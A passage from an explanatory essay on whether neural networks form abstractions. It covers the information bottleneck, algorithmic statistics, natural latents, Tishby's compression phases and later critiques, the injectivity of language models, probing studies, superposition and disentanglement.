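Suppose a task needs both shape and colour. One layer has a unit for each, while another has a unit for shape and a unit for "shape XOR colour". Both layers hold the same 2 bits, because one can compute either pair of activations from the other. More generally, for any invertible recoding g, I(X;g(T)) = I(X;T) and I(g(T);Y) = I(T;Y), so T and g(T) have the same bottleneck score for every β.

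The first layer is more useful to the rest of the network than the second. A later unit can get the colour from a single activation in the first layer, but in the second it has to combine both activations, and comparing a weighted sum of them with a threshold is not enough. *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), which applies the method to deep networks, describes minimizing the information kept about the input as a way to obtain the "simplest" statistic. Simplicity here means keeping few bits, and a layer that does so can still be hard for later units to decode.

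*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) makes the same point with pairs of small classifiers that score equally, although one of each pair is clearly preferable because its representation is simpler or more robust. For example, a unit could output −1 for squares and 1 for circles, or 0 for squares and 0.001 for circles. Without noise, both carry 1 bit about shape, but a tiny disturbance would obscure the difference between shapes in the second.

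The bottleneck measures two of the four philosophical criteria, simplification and relevance to a named task. It does not measure generalization, because Tishby and colleagues assume that the joint probabilities of X and Y are already known. A layer that looked up the shape in a list of 32 memorized facts would score as well as one that applied a rule. The bottleneck also does not measure use, because the score depends only on T, X and Y and would be the same if later layers ignored T.

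### Regularity and noise

Several researchers have tried to define the essence of data without specifying a task. The oldest approach uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs a binary string x. In 1973 Andrei Kolmogorov suggested describing x in two parts. The first specifies a set S that contains x, and the second gives x's index in a list of S's members, which takes log₂|S| bits. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi developed the theory of these two-part codes in *Algorithmic Statistics*. If the two parts together are as short as the shortest program for x, S is an algorithmic sufficient statistic, and it is minimal if no simpler set gives an equally short description. *Algorithmic information theory* describes such a model as expressing "the essence of the data".

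*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* illustrates a two-part code for binary strings in which the first part is the number of ones. For a string of 1,000 binary digits with 300 ones in no particular order, stating the number 300 takes about 10 bits and picking out the string among all those with 300 ones takes about 876 more, for a total of about 886 bits instead of 1,000. The first part records the regularity, that ones are fairly rare, and the second records their arbitrary arrangement.

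This division between regularity and noise differs from the division between shape and nuisance variation. In a grainy photograph of a red square at position five, the grain is noise, but the position is as much a regularity as the shape is. What counts as noise also depends on the amount of data. For a collection of 1,000 pictures drawn at random from the 32, the first part of the code would describe how to draw the 32 pictures, and the second would use 5 bits per picture to specify which one it is. The shape in any particular picture would then be specified in the second part, which the theory treats as noise.

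There are also technical problems. No program can compute K(x) for every x. Gács and colleagues found rare objects whose simplest adequate model is at least as complex as the object itself, so separating the regularity from the noise does not simplify them. A more recent objection concerns the structure function, a curve that *Meaningful Information* describes as the length of the shortest two-part code for a given limit on the model's complexity. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) proves that this curve is flat for all strings that share little information with the halting sequence, an uncomputable record of which programs eventually stop. Strings from the physical world presumably share very little with it. If so, more complex models barely shorten the code, and the "essence" of any real photograph would be almost empty. The paper's remedy is to restrict the models, as statisticians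 do when they use the related minimum description length principle, but someone then has to choose which models to permit, much as someone had to choose Y.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) restricts the observer's computing power instead, and measures only the structure that such an observer could extract. For example, a pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks random to anyone who lacks its secret starting value. Its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but an observer with limited time would find only noise. By design, the measure doesn't depend on whether the structure is relevant to any later task. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) reports that an approximation of the measure can serve as a training objective, but that the extracted structure isn't necessarily useful.

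The algorithmic approach captures simplification better than the bottleneck does, because it measures the length of a description and not just the number of alternatives. It also captures part of what generalization requires. Suppose there were 8,000 positions instead of 8, and the data included a shape label for each of the 32,000 pictures. Storing the labels one by one would take about 32,000 bits. A program that checks for corners would probably be much shorter, and it would also work on a square at a position missing from the data. However, the approach doesn't measure relevance to a task or whether later layers use the regularity.

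### What is relevant far away

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that the world itself determines which details matter. In an early essay, *What is Abstraction?*, he defined an abstract model as one that keeps exactly the information needed to answer a chosen set of queries. A street map of New York leaves out potholes and power lines but has enough information to answer questions about routes. He noted that this definition involved some "cheating", because anything counts as a map of anything else if the queries are limited to those it can be used to answer. His answer was that some large sets of queries all depend on roughly the same information. For example, the temperature, volume and number of particles of a gas are enough to predict nearly everything about it that people measure with ordinary instruments.

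Wentworth later developed this into the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides into three parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything relevant to things far away. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use, and the third is that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones. Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. If it is true, "square" would be a better idea than "red square or blue circle" for reasons that don't depend on anyone's task.

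His favourite example is a gear. Each atom's motion affects its neighbours, but noise soon overwhelms the effect, and another part of the machine responds only to the gear's rotation speed. The speed is also redundant, because one could estimate it from any small patch of the metal. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives a procedure for finding redundant information in a set of many variables. Each round picks a variable at random, discards its value, and draws a new one consistent with all the others. The information that survives many rounds is redundant. If the variables are a coin toss and an accurate written record of it, the result survives indefinitely, because each can be restored from the other. If the record has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, almost no information about the original toss remains after 100 rounds.

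Wentworth connects the two ideas with what he calls the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. In a long chain of variables where each depends only on the one before, information about the first variable can never increase along the chain. It must level off, and in the limit the only information left is what each step preserves completely.

However, the theorem does not show that the surviving summary is small. If every link in a chain copies its whole input, the theorem holds, but the "summary" is the entire input. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* calls the claim about small summaries "basically proven", provided the proofs hold up, but acknowledges in the same passage that the dimension of the summary "hasn't actually been addressed yet". This seems a large gap, since smallness is most of what the claim asserts. The limit of infinite distance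 also suits everyday concepts poorly. A gear's speed matters to the next gear but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy, so noise wipes it out at a great enough distance.

A later version avoids infinite limits. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider a hidden quantity L and two observations, X₁ and X₂. L is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once L is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
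- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines L, and so does X₂ alone.

Suppose someone takes two pictures of the same object, which moves at random in between, so that the shape and colour stay the same but the positions are unrelated. The pair (shape, colour) is then a natural latent, because either picture reveals it and the pictures are otherwise unrelated. It keeps 2 bits and drops position, even though no task has been specified. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any other quantity that makes the observations independent once it is known must contain all the information in the natural latent, and that their results hold approximately when the conditions do. They expect that a system which has to predict one observation from another through a limited channel will often come to represent natural latents. This is an intuition, not a theorem, but it suggests a plausible role for a narrow layer. Predicting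 the second picture from the first requires only shape and colour, whereas an autoencoder also has to reproduce the position.

Natural latents don't always exist, and when they do, they are unique only up to an invertible recoding, so the definition doesn't determine how the information is encoded. A reader of *What is Abstraction?* asked whether encrypted information would still count as an abstraction. Wentworth replied that he had ignored limits on computation, and that he expected a version that accounted for them to rule out encrypted information.

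The choice of observations also largely determines which features count as essential, as the choice of task did before. If X₁ and X₂ are small patches from inside one object, each shows the object's colour but not its shape, since a patch from the middle of a red square looks just like one from the middle of a red circle. Only colour is then redundant. A defender can answer that physics determines the right way to divide a system into observations, since things interact mainly with their neighbours. That works well for gears, but it's less clear how to apply it to photographs, where the natural parts might be patches, objects or whole scenes.

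Wentworth's approach comes closest to explaining generalization, because one can, by definition, learn redundant information in one place and apply it in another. It also captures relevance, defined as what matters to distant parts of the world rather than to a task. It simplifies by using the smallest summary that preserves this information, but does not show that the summary is small. The theorems do not address whether a given network's later layers use such a summary.

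### Absolute abstraction

In *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) define abstraction without any reference to a representation's content. They argue that abstraction depends on the breadth of the training data as well as the network's depth. They base their approach on renormalization, a technique from physics that repeatedly removes small-scale detail from a system and rescales what is left.

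One approach is to model a layer as n yes-or-no features, ordered from the broadest to the most detailed, and study how often each combination of features occurs. A procedure then adapts the model to a wider range of data without adding features, much as a zoologist might fit a second continent's animals into a catalogue the same size as the one for the first. The procedure adds a new broadest feature, which is on half the time and unrelated to the others, then resets all the features to "off" in a certain fraction of cases, and finally deletes the most detailed feature. That fraction is chosen to keep the entropy, the average number of bits per item, the same. On this account, a layer can become more abstract without holding fewer bits, because broad distinctions replace fine ones.

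Repeating the procedure leads to the same final distribution from any starting point with that entropy. This fixed point describes the n broadest features of a Hierarchical Feature Model with infinitely many features. In the model, the probability of a combination s is

h(s) = exp(−g m(s)) / Z

where m(s) is the position of the most detailed feature that is on, g is a constant, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three features and exp(−g) = 1/4, all features are off about 70 percent of the time, and only the broadest is on about 17 percent of the time. Each of the two combinations that reach the second level has a probability of about 4 percent, and each of the four that reach the third has about 1 percent. Only the level of detail matters. Orientale Caputo and colleagues propose to measure how abstract a layer is by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from this kind of distribution,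 with smaller values meaning more abstract.

Orientale Caputo and colleagues first tested the idea on deep belief networks, which are stacks of layers that each learn, without labels, to model the activity of the layer below. The networks had ten hidden layers, narrowing from 500 units to 5. In one series, the training data started with shifted and rotated images of the handwritten digit 2, then grew to include the other digits, clothing, letters and finally small photographs. The divergence generally fell as depth and the breadth of the data increased together. At a fixed depth, however, it first fell and then rose as the data became broader. The researchers take this to mean that abstraction needs both depth and broad data. It could also mean that a small network runs out of capacity. They give that explanation for one network whose representation collapsed when they added the photographs.

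The autoencoder results were clearer. The divergence fell as the number of hidden layers or the range of images increased. The bottleneck had 12 units throughout, so its narrowness cannot explain the difference. For the network with six hidden layers and the broadest data, the ten most frequent combinations were also the ten most probable in the theory. In a separate comparison, autoencoders with a linear output layer and more than three hidden layers tended to memorize individual images instead of detecting features, even though they also had a bottleneck.

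These tests gave the researchers some freedom in fitting the theory to the networks. A network's units have no built-in order, so the researchers searched for the order, and the value of g, that gave the best match. The fitted values of g also approached the point at which the theoretical distribution becomes uniform, with every combination equally likely. Orientale Caputo and colleagues reply that the layers were far from uniform, but they acknowledge that the networks and the range of data were small.

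A larger problem is that a layer's score depends only on how often each combination occurs. A layer that ignored its input and produced random combinations with the right frequencies would count as perfectly abstract, although it would carry no information about any picture. The definition therefore captures one kind of simplification, the replacement of fine distinctions with broad ones, but does not measure whether a layer's features are relevant to a task. Broad training data may well help a network generalize, but the experiments measured only the frequencies of hidden states, not how the networks treated kinds of images missing from their training or what the decoder did with the broadest features.

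## Whether hidden layers discard information

The information bottleneck describes what an ideal summary would keep, but it does not show that training a network produces one. Naftali Tishby, one of its inventors, came to think that training does. He and his colleagues argued that deep networks learn largely by losing information about their input, which would mean that Locke's "leaving out" can be measured in bits. Most of the dispute that followed took place between 2017 and 2019 and concerned networks that are tiny by present standards. It matters again because one group of researchers proved in 2025 that large language models almost surely lose no information about their input, while another reported in 2026 that these models learn much as Tishby described.

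### Tishby's two phases

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky noted that no later layer can recover information an earlier one has lost, because each layer computes its activations only from those of the layer before. They then argued on theoretical grounds that hidden layers have to lose some information if the network is to generalize. Suppose a layer has about K distinguishable states and training uses n examples. The information the layer appears to carry about the label, measured on the training data, can differ from the true amount by up to an amount proportional to K/√n. K is roughly 2 to the power of the number of bits the layer keeps about the input, so each extra bit doubles K and quadruples the number of examples needed to keep the same bound.

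This argument relies on a worst-case guarantee. A network with a weak guarantee may still do well, so the argument gives a reason to expect compression but doesn't show that networks need it. The 2015 paper does not describe any phases of training, though later writers often credit it with predicting two.

The phases come from an experiment by Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), reported in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They trained small networks on random samples from a set of 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits. The digits stood for points on a sphere, and the label was a yes-or-no property that does not change when the sphere is rotated. Because of this symmetry, the patterns fall into 64 groups. A layer needs to keep only the group, which takes at most 6 of the 12 bits. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, and their non-linear function was tanh, which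 squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To count bits, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into.

For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they lost information about the input while mostly keeping what they had about the label. Fifty networks with different random starting weights showed a similar pattern. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second period the compression phase and attributed it to randomness in training. Early on, different batches of examples push the weights in much the same direction. After about 350 epochs, the batches mostly push in different directions, so the weights move largely at random. The researchers argued that this random movement erases irrelevant detail, and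 they believed this process largely explains why deep networks generalize.

Their own results were mixed. When they trained on only 5 percent of the patterns, the compression phase also removed a good deal of information about the label. They suggested that the phases would appear in larger networks too, but on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they checked only how random the weight changes were and did not measure how much information the layers held.

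### How the bins produced the result

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same result. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training in the ReLU layers, with no compression phase. They found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST, using a different method to estimate information.

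They explained the difference with a single unit that computes tanh(wx), where x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At w = 0.01, every activation is close to 0 and falls into one of the two middle bins, so the bin gives 1 bit of information about x. At w = 1, the activations spread fairly evenly over the 30 bins, and the bin gives about 4.9 bits. At w = 100, almost 99 percent of the activations fall into the two outermost bins, and the bin gives only about 1.1 bits. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights spread its positive activations further apart.

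Saxe and colleagues also found compression when they trained on the whole dataset at once, which removes the random differences between batches. Those differences therefore can't be the main cause of compression. Some networks generalized without compressing, and others compressed without generalizing well.

One of their experiments gives more support to the idea that hidden layers discard information. They gave a network inputs that were only partly relevant to the task. Its hidden layer lost information about the irrelevant inputs while the network was learning the labels, not in a later phase. The layer's total information about the input still rose, so measuring only the total would not have revealed the loss.

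Later measurements did not confirm the original account. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks compress only sometimes, and that some other activation functions without an upper limit also produce compression. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase in a ten-category classifier, and the number of phases seemed to vary by layer. The first switch to compression came when the loss started to fall faster, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen it when the errors were already small.

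Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, identified a more basic problem, which was that the quantity researchers were trying to measure could not have changed during training. Tanh always gives a larger output for a larger sum, so it never merges two different sums. For all but a vanishingly small set of weights, a network with such a function is injective, meaning that it gives different inputs different activations, so one can in principle work out the input from the activations. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, the true information in every layer is therefore 12 bits before, during and after training. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the measured curves flattened out towards this value. If the input varies continuously, the true information is infinite.

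Binning had nevertheless picked up a real change in the representations. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* calls the true quantity "vacuous" for such networks but the measured compression seemingly meaningful. To find out what the compression meant, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to every hidden unit, which makes the true information finite and lets it change. The information fell when the representations of inputs with the same label formed tight clusters, because the noise then made them hard to tell apart. Even a network with no non-linear function showed some of this effect, so it does not always come from saturation, in which activations crowd at the ends of tanh's range.

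Clustering did not seem to explain why these networks generalized. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a second version with a constraint on the weights that kept most units away from their extreme values. The clusters and the compression disappeared, but accuracy on test examples was 98 percent, compared with 97 percent for the original. In the original network, the loss on test examples began to rise after about 3,200 epochs, while two of its layers were still compressing.

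They also examined a convolutional network trained on MNIST. In the hidden layers, knowing only which activations were positive was enough to distinguish practically all of the 10,000 test images, even though the network used pooling. This matters for Buckner's argument, which relies on pooling to leave out information. A single pooling unit loses the exact position of a line, but a layer contains many such units covering overlapping parts of the image, and their combined activations can still identify the image. In the network's last two layers, images of the same digit became closer to each other than to images of other digits after a single epoch of training.

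### Compression in large language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, revived Tishby's theory for large language models. Sorting activations into bins takes too much memory when each representation has thousands of dimensions, so they used a method called the soft-entropy estimator. It works as follows:

1. Scale each token's representation to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
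2. Choose 100 directions at random and calculate how closely the representation points along each of them.
3. Turn the 100 results into shares that add up to 1, with the largest shares for the closest directions.
4. Average the shares over all the tokens in a sample of text and calculate the entropy of the average. It is high if the representations point in many directions and low if they point in only a few.
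5. Repeat the calculation for each label separately, for example for all occurrences of "dog", and subtract the average of these entropies from the overall entropy.

The difference estimates how many bits the representations carry about the label. Suppose there are only two directions and a text contains "cat" and "dog" equally often. If "cat" has average shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and "dog" has 0.1 and 0.9, the overall average is 0.5 and 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy for each word alone is 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 0.53 bits. If the shares later become 0.6 and 0.4 for "cat" and 0.4 and 0.6 for "dog", the estimate falls to 0.03 bits, although the two words still have different representations. Conklin and colleagues average the results over all of a model's layers and rescale them so that models of different sizes can be compared.

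Their main example is OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. At first, its representations gained information about the text that follows. Then, for most of training, they slowly lost information about the input while keeping most of what predicts the output. The change came roughly when the loss stopped falling quickly. This is close to the pattern that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported, but in a network millions of times larger, and it can't easily be explained by tanh outputs crowding into the same bins.

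The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo2 behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-weight version did not. It gained information in the same way, then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the ideal trade-off. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress a given amount of data well. But in the Pythia family of models, the 1.4-billion-weight model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-weight model was still gaining information late in training. Both were trained on only about 7 percent as much text as the OLMo2 models, and Conklin and colleagues consider the larger one undertrained. The amount of training relative to a model's size may therefore matter more than size alone.

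Most of these results use a single token as the input label and the next token as the output label, because longer passages rarely occur often enough in a sample to give reliable averages. A loss of information about the input therefore means that the representation at the word "dog" depends less on the word being "dog". The model may be using the same space for the words before it. Conklin and colleagues found some evidence of this: in models with better benchmark scores, a smaller proportion of the information was about the current token and more was about its immediate context. With labels of three or four tokens, the models lost information about both the input and the output. "Forgetting" seems a strong word for the single-token result. That result is also averaged over layers, so it cannot show whether deeper layers compress more than earlier ones.

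The paper reports a correlation of 0.76 across 47 models between benchmark scores and preference information, meaning how much the representations reveal about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. The correlation for compression, measured as bits about the output per bit about the input, was 0.52. That is substantial, but it doesn't show that compression made the models better, because better training could improve both. For instruction-following benchmarks alone, the correlation was only 0.07.

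### A proof that language models lose nothing

In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformer language models are almost surely injective. This means that, given random starting weights, any two different prompts have different final representations at their last tokens with probability one.

In a network with only two weights, each setting of the weights is a point on a plane, and the settings that give two particular prompts identical representations form curves at most. A randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing on one of these curves. The proof extends this idea to real transformers in four steps.

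A transformer's output is a real-analytic function of its weights, which means it depends on them in an especially smooth way. The squared distance between the representations of two prompts is therefore also a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a plane.

To rule out "zero everywhere", Nikolaou and colleagues need only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, which they construct by hand. If the prompts end in different tokens, the network can pass the last token's vector through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can copy information from the first position where they differ.

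There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the bad settings for all pairs of prompts combined still have zero volume. Random starting weights therefore avoid them with probability one.

The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps, although training could in theory move the weights onto a setting that causes one. Each step of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, is a real-analytic operation. It can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume into one with no volume.

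The proof assumes step sizes between 0 and 1 and a smooth non-linear function in the network. The smoothness condition covers GELU, a common choice in language models, but not ReLU, which has a corner at zero. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. Someone could still build a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in six existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the representations of about 5 billion pairs. No two representations were within 0.000001 of each other, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. For two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest representations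 and added each token in the vocabulary separately to each prompt. They found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model. They also published an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a model's hidden states.

They conclude that hidden states are "not abstractions but the prompt in disguise". This is a fair warning about privacy, since a company that stores hidden states is in effect storing its users' text. It is less convincing as a claim about abstraction, because the theorem also applies to an untrained model with random weights. We therefore can't use injectivity to determine whether training has made a layer's contents more general.

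### Close together without coinciding

The results of Conklin and colleagues and of Nikolaou and colleagues concern different properties, although they seem to contradict each other. Without colour, the example of squares and circles has 16 pictures, so identifying one takes 4 bits. Suppose that early in training a unit's activation for a square is 0.1 at the first position, 0.2 at the second, and so on up to 0.8, and that the activations for circles are the negatives of these. Someone who rounds the activations to one decimal place can still identify all 16 pictures.

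Suppose that by the end of training the squares have moved to 0.991, 0.992 and so on up to 0.998, and the circles to the corresponding negative values. Rounding to one decimal place turns every square's activation into 1.0 and every circle's into −1.0, so the only information left is 1 bit giving the shape. If the activations are rounded to three decimal places instead, all 16 are still different and all 4 bits remain.

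| Stage of training | Activations for squares | Bits at one decimal place | Bits at three decimal places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 to 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| Late | 0.991 to 0.998 | 1 | 4 |

An estimator with coarse bins would correctly find that this unit had compressed its input, and a search for collisions would correctly find none. The soft-entropy estimator resembles the coarse rounding, because similar directions receive similar shares, while Nikolaou and colleagues' threshold resembles very fine rounding. The distances they measured grew with depth, but this does not rule out compression at a coarser scale, because the representations may have become longer. Conklin and colleagues remove length before measuring anything.

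Which resolution is appropriate depends on how later layers use the activations. If the next layer's weights are moderate, the difference between 0.991 and 0.998 will hardly change its activations, so position is lost for practical purposes. But a later unit could subtract 0.99 from a square's activation and multiply the result by 100, which would recover the original 0.1 to 0.8. Saxe and colleagues similarly objected that the bins in the binning experiments were part of the researchers' measurement, not of how the network worked.

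### Details that nobody asked about

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found in *What do your logits know?* that many irrelevant details are much easier to read from a network's activations than they would be if they survived only in the third decimal place. In that case, it would be reasonable to say that the network had dropped them. They showed pictures to three models that handle both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was present. They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a property from a network's activations. Most of the probes were linear, so they could use only weighted sums of the activations.

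They probed the hidden layers and also the logits, the scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before it chooses one. The network computes the logits from its last hidden layer, so any detail that a probe can read from them must have survived to that layer. By contrast, the hidden layer from which a probe best reads a given detail could be an early one.

The results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, are below. The first two rows are for computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and the third is for ordinary photographs.

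| Detail | Without a probe | Best hidden layer | Top two logits | Several hundred logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the object in question | 50% | 89% | 56% | 87% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 0.84 |
| Whether a person is present | 50% | 94% | 50% | 92% |

The top two logits, effectively those for "yes" and "no", reveal little about these details. A few hundred logits reveal nearly as much as the best hidden layer, even though the answer needs only one bit. In the third row, the question was never about people. The questions about generated scenes sometimes mentioned an object's colour, size or material, so Fedzechkina and colleagues compared mentioned and unmentioned properties separately. Probes read the mentioned properties more accurately, which suggests that the models favour relevant information, but accuracy on the unmentioned ones was still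 well above chance.

A defender of Tishby's theory could reply that these details are relevant, because the user's next question might be about the person in the photograph and a general-purpose model has to be able to answer it. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the target of the information bottleneck should be for such a model. The reply is plausible, but if almost any detail might become relevant, the theory no longer predicts that a hidden layer will lose anything in particular.

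### Abstraction without loss

*i-RevNet* (2018) showed that a network can classify images well without discarding any information in its hidden layers. Its convolutional network is built from steps that can be undone exactly. In a typical reversible step, the network splits its activations into two halves, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b + F(a), where F can be arbitrarily complicated. Because a is still available, one can calculate F(a) again and subtract it to get b back. The input can therefore be recovered exactly from the last convolutional layer. On ImageNet, the network was as accurate as ordinary ones with a similar number of layers.

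Only the last stage, which turns the final representation into a category, has to lose information. According to the paper, the network can generalize because its representations are gradually rearranged as depth increases, with each category contracting and separating from the others. Goldfeld and colleagues found that much the same clustering explained the supposed loss of information.

Some hidden layers lose information. ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, so a narrow ReLU layer can give two different inputs identical activations. But the evidence shows that a network doesn't have to lose information to generalize. The number of bits a layer keeps is also a poor test of abstraction, because a language model with random weights keeps all of them, and a saturated tanh unit appears to lose most of them whether or not the network generalizes.

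Trained networks often retain the particulars of their inputs, but these make less difference than the features that matter to the task. Abstraction as subtraction, taken literally, therefore describes these networks poorly, since Locke's general ideas leave the particulars out. Berkeley's account fits better, because his geometer's line stands for all lines while still being an inch long. Similarly, a unit that outputs 0.991 for one square and 0.998 for another can stand for squares in general, provided that the later layers treat the two numbers alike.

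## Why a narrow layer need not produce an abstraction

An engineer can try to make a network drop the details of its input by including a layer too narrow to hold them. An autoencoder with such a bottleneck has to exploit regularities in the data, such as the similar brightness that neighbouring pixels usually have. *Squeezing an image through a bottleneck*, an interactive teaching page, cuts a picture into patches of 64 pixels and reduces each to a handful of numbers. The page argues that with only eight numbers, the network "must discover what images actually tend to look like".

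The best-known evidence for this view comes from Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov's *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks* (2006). They trained an autoencoder on pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, using a bottleneck of 30 units. On a sample of test digits, its reconstructions had less than a quarter of the error of principal components analysis with 30 components. They also trained a version with only two units in the bottleneck and plotted the two activations for each picture. Pictures of the same digit mostly gathered in the same region, although the network had never received labels, so the two activations look a lot like an abstraction.

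It isn't clear that the bottleneck produces the abstraction. Training minimizes reconstruction error, so a narrow layer passes on the information that reduces that error most. The digits were already centred and scaled to a standard size, so the pictures differed mostly in shape. In ordinary photographs, such as those of the two Samoyeds, pose and background can affect the error more than shape does.

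### When the nuisance is larger than the signal

A linear autoencoder shows the problem exactly. Suppose each input consists of two independent numbers. The brightness n is a nuisance variable with a variance of 9, and the shape s is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, equally often, so its variance is 1. The bottleneck is a single unit that computes

h = n cos θ + s sin θ

and the decoder uses the same two weights to rebuild n and s from h. The average squared error is then

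E = 1 + 8 sin² θ

Training adjusts θ to minimize this error. At θ = 0° the unit keeps only the brightness and the error is 1, while at θ = 90° it keeps only the shape and the error is 9. The best bottleneck therefore preserves 90 percent of the variance but no information about the shape, so guesses about the shape based on it will be right half the time.

Something similar happens with real images. *Squeezing an image through a bottleneck* calculates the patterns that a linear autoencoder would learn from one image, and the first is essentially the average brightness of a patch. Someone could rescale the inputs so that brightness counts for less, and the bottleneck would then keep the shape, but that person would already have decided that shape matters more than brightness.

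### One unit can hold a great deal

A non-linear autoencoder can preserve both the brightness and the shape with the same single unit, even though a layer can't be any narrower. Suppose the brightness is always 3 or −3, which also gives a variance of 9. A unit that computes n + s then has an activation of −4, −2, 2 or 4, and a non-linear decoder can work out both the brightness and the shape from it.

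The 32 pictures of squares and circles could also pass through one unit if its activation were 1 for the first picture, 2 for the second and so on, and the decoder stored a list of the pictures. One number can even encode two measurements with many decimal places, since 0.37 and 0.52 can be interleaved as 0.3572. A narrow layer can therefore be injective, as the wide layers of language models almost surely are. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as contrived as interleaved digits, but it can produce something like a list. Orientale Caputo and colleagues found that some of their autoencoders tended to memorize individual images despite having a bottleneck.

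Noise and limited precision reduce how much information a unit can hold. If random noise often shifts the activation by 1 or more, the decoder will confuse 2 with 4 more often than −2 with 2, so it will lose the shape before the brightness. The loss function determines which information the network gives up. Here it favors keeping brightness, because mistaking a brightness of 3 for −3 adds 36 to the squared error, whereas mistaking a square for a circle adds only 4.

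### Five features in two dimensions

One might still expect a bottleneck to replace several specific features with fewer, more general ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe a small network that did something else. They trained it to pass five features through two units and then rebuild all five. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives the formula for this kind of network as

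x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the values of the features, W turns them into two activations, Wᵀ turns those back into five numbers, and b adds an adjustable constant to each. Each feature's column in W can be drawn as an arrow on a plane.

The number of features the network kept depended on how often they occurred. When most of them were present in every input, the network gave arrows at right angles to the two features that the researchers had weighted most heavily in the loss, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 percent it kept all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use the term "superposition" for storing more features than there are dimensions.

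In a pentagon, neighbouring arrows are 72° apart (cosine 0.31) and the others are 144° apart (cosine −0.81). Suppose each arrow has length 1.2, so its squared length is 1.44, and b is −0.45 for every feature. If only one feature is present, with a value of 1, its output is 1.44 − 0.45, or about 1. Its neighbours get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the remaining two are negative, so the ReLU sets them to 0. The reconstruction is almost perfect. But if two features 144° apart occur together, both of their outputs are 0, and the feature between them gets 0.44 although it is absent. If each feature is absent 90 percent of the time, two or more of the five occur together in only about 8 percent of inputs, so these mistakes add little to the average error.

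Larger layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear how far their small networks represent real ones. Even so, the example shows that compression need not lead to generalization, since the network stored five specific features without forming a broader one from them. Features in superposition may well be abstract in a large model, but then something other than a shortage of units made them abstract.

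### Factors that unlabelled data cannot separate

Bengio and colleagues recommended that a representation give each factor its own separable part. A bottleneck with as many units as there are factors need not do this, because Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data cannot identify the factors without further assumptions.

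Suppose a program draws circles whose size and brightness are independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on some suitable scale. Now define

u = (size + brightness)/√2 and v = (size − brightness)/√2

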